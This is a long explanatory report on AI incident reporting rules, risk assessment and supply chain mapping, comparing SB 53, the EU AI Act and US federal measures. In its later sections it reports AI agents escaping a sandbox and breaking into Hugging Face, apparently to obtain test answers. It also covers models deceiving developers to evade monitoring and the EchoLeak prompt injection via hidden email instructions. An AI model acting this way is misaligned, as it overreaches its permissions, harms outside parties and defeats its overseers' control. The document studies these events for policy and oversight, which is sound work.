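# AI Incident Reporting, All-Hazards Risk Assessment and the Mapping of AI Supply Chain Dependencies

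## What do incident reporting, all-hazards assessment and dependency mapping mean for AI?

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority that an AI system has caused harm, or that its security or its developer's control over it has failed. An all-hazards risk assessment estimates the risk of anything that could disrupt a service, from a cyberattack to a flood. Dependency mapping traces which organisations rely on which others. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers reported accidents long before AI companies did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine such industries in the United States to see what would carry over to AI.

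Governments have begun to require incident reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals would treat these companies much like operators of power grids or telephone networks, which must also assess their risks and know their suppliers.

### Hazards, near misses and incidents

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model. The app's developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on specialised datasets from two unrelated hospitals. Suppose that some records in one hospital's dataset list drug doses ten times too high.

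The term for this problem depends on when someone notices it. If the app's developer spots the bad records before training, they are a hazard, which is a source of possible harm. If the developer misses them and releases the app, but a doctor catches a tenfold dose in a summary before anyone takes it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the doctor misses the error and a patient falls ill, it is an incident.

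Specialists draw the lines in different places. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, alongside events that do harm. They put hazards in a separate class of "issues", together with what they call situations, where a hazard has met the outside world but no event has followed (the app is on sale, say, and has not yet printed a wrong dose). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) splits the field at actual harm instead. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, its paper on the subject, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

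- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, the assets and services whose loss would seriously damage a country;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance involving an AI system that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and near misses count as hazards.

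This distinction matters when it is written into a rule. A duty to report "incidents", as the OECD defines them, would not require anyone to tell an authority about what the doctor caught. Yet most of the events we could learn from may be near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. It is unknown whether AI failures occur in similar proportions.

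Suppose an intruder broke into the developer's systems and planted the wrong doses, an attack known as data poisoning. That is a security failure even if the developer finds the records before training and no patient is ever at risk. Wei and Heim separate such cases from safety incidents because safety measures protect people from the AI system, while security measures protect the system from people. Rules for frontier developers tend to cover both, so "incident" here broadly means an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or in which its security or control fails. Each law narrows this definition differently.

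### Reporting, sharing and response

People in the field often use "incident reporting" loosely for any flow of information about AI failures. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop on 14 May at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates three activities. The example of the wrong doses makes the differences between them easier to see.

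| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | With the wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing | Between developers, researchers and governments | The developer warns other companies that the hospital's records are corrupt |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the event, within a set period | Usually from company to authority | The developer formally notifies a regulator that a patient fell ill |
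| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Varies with the case | The developer withdraws the app, removes the records and retrains the model |

Confusing them causes practical problems. If a company fears that a warning to its peers will count as an admission to a regulator, it will warn them less. And a regulator that receives a report within the hour may still have nobody able to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum makes both points in an issue brief of the same title. The Forum also runs its own sharing scheme. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities (such as data poisoning), threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the scheme with "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any.

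The brief also argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing rather than formal reports. This argument deserves some caution because the companies that would have to file those reports are the Forum's own members. Wei and Heim provide some support for it, having found that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, but they see no reason why a government could not make one compulsory.

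### Mandatory, voluntary and confidential reports

Whether the law requires a report is a separate question from who learns the reporter's identity. In an open system, the identity is not secret; in a confidential one, the recipient knows it and protects it; in an anonymous one, only the reporter knows it. A mandatory report can be confidential, and most mandatory systems for companies in Wei and Heim's nine industries are either confidential or open.

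Legislators mostly require incident reporting only for severe harm. In the US, airlines must report certain accidents, and hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report file 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's central database. The main aim of mandatory reporting is accountability, and some evidence suggests that it works. Wei and Heim cite research finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent.

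Voluntary reporting systems aim at learning from incidents, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System is a widely cited model. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. Aviation workers have submitted more than two million reports since 1975. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar system for AI, run by NIST.

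Aviation's record is impressive, but it may not carry over to AI. When the US railroad regulator copied the system, again with NASA as host, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would be more like rail, because developers compete hard, have been reluctant to disclose technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other schemes. A purely voluntary system is therefore unlikely to work well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

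### Where the all-hazards idea comes from

All-hazards risk assessment, the second tool, deals with possible future events rather than past incidents, and it comes from emergency planning. During the Cold War, civil defence in the United States meant preparing civilians for military attack, especially nuclear attack. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, recalls the "Duck and Cover" campaign and the publicity for fallout shelters. State governors were more immediately concerned about natural disasters and wanted to use the same money and equipment for them. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* recounts that the programmes became "dual use" over time.

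President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 to coordinate the response to both natural and man-made disasters. In practice it concentrated at first on nuclear attack, according to the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Civil Defense from the Cold War to Contemporary Threats*, and turned towards natural disasters after the Cold War. *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management* notes that planners added terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Planning for all hazards is practical because an agency will eventually face more than one kind of threat, and evacuation routes and spare generators are useful whatever the cause of the emergency.

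Critical infrastructure law adopted the same idea. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, for example, requires registration, risk management and incident reporting for listed classes of asset. The usual hazard groups are cyber, personnel, supply chain, physical and natural. For a frontier AI developer, these might include hackers stealing a model, an employee tampering with a training run, a cloud company cutting off service, a break-in at a data centre, and a flood there.

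"Hazard" has a broader meaning here than in the OECD's definition. An earthquake that destroys a data centre is a hazard to the developer's service, but it is not an AI hazard under the OECD's definition because it does not arise from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. A company that studied only the effects of its models on the world would miss this risk.

### Compute, data and models

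Hopkins and colleagues use "AI supply chains" to mean the networks of organisations that contribute models, datasets and other components to AI products. An upstream organisation supplies something that a downstream organisation needs. The healthcare app is downstream of three kinds of supplier.

- **Compute** is the chips, data centres and cloud services on which models train and run. If the cloud company that hosts the app loses power, the app stops.
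- **Data** is the material from which models learn, such as the two hospitals' records.
- **Models** are themselves an input when one company builds on another's, as the app's developer does with the language model.

Each of these links is a dependency if the supplier's failure or withdrawal would impair the app. A dependency is more worrying when many companies share it. If fifty apps use the same language model, a bad update can disable all fifty at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

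Nobody can identify these links by inspecting the finished product. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to ingredients in a blended soup, because once a developer has fine-tuned a model, it is hard to say which component produced which behaviour. A company also tends to know its direct suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers, so two inputs that look independent may share a source further up the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues map the links as a network of points and arrows, covering data and models but leaving compute to later work.

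### How the three tools fit together

In the case of the patient who fell ill, the developer reports the app, the dose and the harm to an authority. A map of dependencies shows who else trained on that hospital's records. Without the map, the warning may go no further than the authority, and a second app, built by a company that has never heard of the first, may keep printing tenfold doses.

The risk assessment should have come first. If the developer had asked what could go wrong with its suppliers, it would have had reason to consider corrupt data and check the records before training. The incident report improves the next assessment, because the developer can now base its estimate of how often suppliers send bad data on at least one case. The dependency map also helps, since an assessor can hardly estimate the effect of losing a supplier nobody has identified.

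### Why press-based databases cannot replace them

Several public databases already collect AI incidents. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mainly news articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage automatically. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the second. The gap is partly due to differences in method. For instance, the Monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an event that stays in the news for weeks can produce several entries.

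The larger problem is the incidents that never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an event must pass through: the harm must occur and be detectable; someone must recognise it as an AI failure; a record must exist and survive; the record must reach someone who reports it; the database must pick up that report; and the report must fit the database's scope. Corrupt records that a developer quietly deletes before training will rarely pass all six. Neither will the error that the doctor corrects in a summary, since the doctor has little reason to contact a newspaper. Even the patient's illness may be missing from the database if the hospital attributes the wrong dose to human error.

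The incidents that do get reported are a skewed sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, warns that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing emotional dependence rarely produce a single event to report. Trends in the number of reported incidents are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI raises the count, while familiarity lowers it by making each new failure less newsworthy.

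Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because the 2025 entries included broad accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, as well as individual tragedies. Neither increase shows whether chatbots became more dangerous, because that also depends on how many such conversations took place.

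Causes are even harder to establish from press reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe what happened but omit the activity logs and design details that an investigator would need to establish why the system followed the instructions. A database built on such material cannot replace incident reports, and without details of a system's components it cannot replace a dependency map either. It is an even weaker substitute for a risk assessment, because a developer also has to plan for hazards that have not yet made the news, such as floods and insider threats.

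The databases are still useful. Croxton and colleagues think they are better suited to public accountability than to government analysis, and Mengesha and colleagues treat their counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. One weakness is their dependence on volunteers and inconsistent donations, which CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes. But outsiders have few other sources, because the European, Californian and New York rules that compel developers to report do not require anyone to publish the individual reports.

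## What must frontier developers report under the rules in force?

Two laws in force in December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, require frontier developers as a class to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will also require this from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has so far issued a demand for disclosure and a list of voluntary practices. Most of these rules require a report only after someone has been harmed.

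### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's database of AI laws has the full text, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

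Both groups must report a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines as any of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts; whoever holds them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
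4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the manner of it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count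 as property damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model.

These definitions leave out many incidents. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and read its customer records, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The patient who fell ill after the transcription app printed a tenfold dose suffered bodily injury, but nobody stole weights or lost control of a model, so that case also falls outside the Act.

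Deception is the only category that requires no injury or damage, and it depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. The Act does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", and it sets no numerical threshold for a material increase in risk. A company that finds a model disabling its own monitoring has to decide whether the behaviour was deceptive and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. If the company answers no to either question, the Act does not require it to report the behaviour.

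The narrow wording looks deliberate. The drafters left property damage out of the reporting definition of "critical safety incident" but included it in the Act's chapter on whistleblowers. That chapter uses the same term to determine which employees it protects, and there it covers a breach of model weights that leads only to property damage.

#### Clocks, contents and confidentiality

Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline depends on whether the danger is still to come. A malfunction that was about to seriously injure someone would fall under the 24-hour deadline even if it had hurt nobody yet, provided that it met one of the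 four definitions. One that killed someone and then ended would fall under the 15-day deadline. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's summary, at one point instead describes the 24-hour deadline as applying to incidents that involve death or serious injury.

Both deadlines are counted from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice an incident and reports it two weeks later has met the deadline.

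The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The Act requires no analysis of causes. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to. Members of the public can report through the same office.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, which will give outsiders their first official information about what developers have reported.

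#### Risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also report when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because a developer can use a new model to write code or do research long before any customer or outside tester sees it. The developer must also explain in its published safety framework how it manages this risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

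The summaries provide limited information because the developer chooses what to assess and how to summarise it. The office must also keep them confidential. Still, if it reads four a year from each company, it may notice when a later incident contradicts them.

#### Penalties and verification

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That maximum equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so the Act sets no fine if they fail to do so.

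Enforcing the reporting duty also requires someone to notice when a report is missing. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The paper was written before the law took effect, so its criticism is of the text and not of how the law has worked in practice. However, no provision in the text resolves the problem.

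Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) give a more sympathetic account in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The report's findings on implementation suggest that California still has to set up much of this checking. The open choices it lists include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. It also concludes that the state will need stronger evaluators and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

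### New York and Illinois

Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and amendments then brought it close to California's law, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

New York's amended Act differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline and fines. Developers will have 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a safety incident to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not have to report to New York under it in December 2026.

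Illinois followed with SB 315. A developer that operates nationally will therefore have to check the same event against several state laws and, in practice, meet the shortest deadline that applies. New York's deadline gives it three days to decide whether an odd episode in a training run counts as deception.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55, the only one that applies today, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. It will apply to frontier developers only if they also provide such a system.

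The two articles share a definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

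This covers much more than California's list. One patient becoming seriously ill is enough, as is a discriminatory decision that injures nobody. The harm must still have happened, so near misses are not covered.

#### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

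The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and other companies have to show it some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the commitment on incidents, and Meta declined to sign.

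Commitment 9 of the Code deals with serious incidents. It begins with finding them: signatories should consider reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and should make it easier for users and downstream companies to tell them about problems. After that the clock depends on the type of harm. A developer must send its first report within:

- two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
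- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so.

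The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and its recommended actions for the authorities. By the final report, the developer must add an analysis of root causes that describes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Developers keep the records for at least five years.

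California's SB 53 does not require developers to report the theft of model weights alone. The Code requires a report within five days if the breach is serious, although the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. The Code covers near misses only as supporting data in a report about a more serious event, so a developer whose safeguards caught every failure would never have to report any.

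Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

#### Article 73 and the omnibus

Article 73 sets deadlines in the law itself. A provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The report is due immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.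 The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Article 73 duty was due to start in August 2026. The EU's "omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it does not apply until those dates. The omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

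If the transcription app counted as high-risk, the AI Act would require its developer to report the patient's illness and investigate the cause, but only once the delayed rules start. The company that trained the underlying language model might have to report the illness under Article 55, but it could argue that its model had little to do with the illness, since the wrong doses came from a hospital's records that someone else used for fine-tuning. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may impose similar duties in some cases.

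### What US federal law requires

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53. In a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their products.

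The federal rule closest to an incident-reporting requirement comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company, including its finances. These disclosures are public, unlike the reports to California or the AI Office.

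The SEC rule protects shareholders, which limits its use for AI safety. Damage that an agent caused to a third party's systems might be immaterial to a developer with billions in revenue. The reporting period starts when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers it. The rule doesn't cover private companies, although Anthropic filed for a public offering in late October 2026.

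#### The White House's demand

In late September the heads of six large technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes its standards as voluntary. On 4 October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its official term for AI.)

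Days later, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, says the task force called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The wording sounds like law, but the UA.News article notes that no sanction or mechanism for monitoring compliance was specified.

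The task force's next actions are better evidence that the demand imposed no legal duty. On 15 October it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process through which developers could report. Two days later, Clayton explained in an interview why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It would not need to consider this if the government had already made reporting mandatory. On 12 November Michael was still describing progress on national reporting standards, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force has 120 days from its creation to send the president its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027.

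A developer that ignored the demand in December 2026 would therefore risk the administration's displeasure rather than a fine. Companies that want federal contracts may still have a strong incentive to comply.

#### The voluntary practices

The most detailed American text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026 by three federal agencies: NIST (technical standards), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The ninth is "Notify Government".

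The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. If a hacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the event counts as an ordinary cyber incident. If the agent breaks out of its test environment because that is a quick way to finish the task, the event is a control incident. Hoefer points out that this is true whether or not the event affects anyone outside the company.

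The definition therefore covers much of what SB 53 omits, since it does not require injury, deception or a link to catastrophe. It would include the case in which an agent read another company's customer records, but not the intelligence service's theft of the weights, because the AI system was the target of that incident rather than its source.

The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with dedicated centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. The developer should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those whose systems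 were used only to reach the final target.

None of this is compulsory, but voluntary standards can gain force indirectly. A lawyer's article in the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Courts have had little chance to test that prediction so far.

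SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal text instead, but failing to meet it violates California law. The October practices would probably need firmer deadlines to qualify. A later version might have them, because NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from early November, lists updating the agency's incident response guidelines among its areas for future work.

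### Reporting duties in other countries

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the EU and nineteen other "middle powers" have done instead. It defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy the models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues read the legal texts provision by provision, as they stood on 30 July 2026.

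A survey of twenty jurisdictions concludes that they "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of them have provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious-incident reporting). But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and hardly any impose a binding duty on the company that builds the model.

Reporting duties also tend to fall on companies other than the developers of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues describe duties that "travel down channels borrowed from other regimes", meaning that a government relies on an existing reporting duty, for instance in financial supervision or platform regulation, to catch AI failures too. The older regime's rules then determine which events trigger a report, and the duty falls on those the regime already supervises. If a bank's AI assistant sends payments to the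 wrong accounts, the bank may have to tell its supervisor that a service failed. The model's developer does not have to report to anyone, and the supervisor may never learn that other banks had the same problem with the same model.

Borrowing an existing reporting channel has the advantage that its staff already know how to use it. This may be good enough for harm that looks like an ordinary bank failure or data breach, but it works badly for an event that no older regime anticipated, such as a model evading its developer's monitoring.

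The frontier laws share some of these weaknesses. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act by Gomez and others, which found that neither law provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires near misses to be reported, or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same three gaps among the middle powers, so the absence of a local developer cannot explain them.

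The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different sample. It assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The indicator combines the two, so a country might do badly because it lacks either one.

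### The rules compared

The table shows the rules under each instrument with a defined reporting duty or request, as of December 2026. For Article 55, it gives the Code of Practice's deadlines, which bind only signatories.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Which events | Recipient | Time allowed | Contents | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident; three require harm | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
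| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, on California's thresholds | Safety incidents, close to California's definition | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Under the Code: harm, chain of events, evidence and response, then updates and root causes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
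| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Initial report, then an investigation with corrective action | Set by member states within the Act's limits | Waits for the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SEC rule | Companies listed in the US | Cybersecurity incidents material to investors | The public, through an SEC filing | 4 business days from finding the incident material | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact | General securities enforcement | In force |
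| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials; process still in design | "Immediately" | Not specified | None specified | Announced October 2026; no known legal force |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | Centres at NIST and the NSA | No binding deadline | The agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | None | Voluntary since October 2026 |

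## How did those rules perform in the incidents of 2026?

The reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that the state's new law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached other outside systems without permission. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from victims, outside researchers and companies that chose to publish.

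### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. OpenAI had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to the test.

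Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, which seemed to relate to cybersecurity tests. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

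Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had already detected irregular activity in May. This complicates any deadline that runs from "discovery", because a developer can notice strange behaviour weeks before it understands what its agents have done.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

California legislators held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". In September the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement specifies which part of the definition the breach failed to meet, so the reasons must be inferred from the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

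The breach clearly falls outside three of the four categories of critical safety incident. The categories for compromised model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and nobody died or was injured. The category for catastrophic risk covers this kind of conduct, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it requires actual harm on a catastrophic scale, and the breach caused far less.

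The remaining category is deception of the developer, which counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

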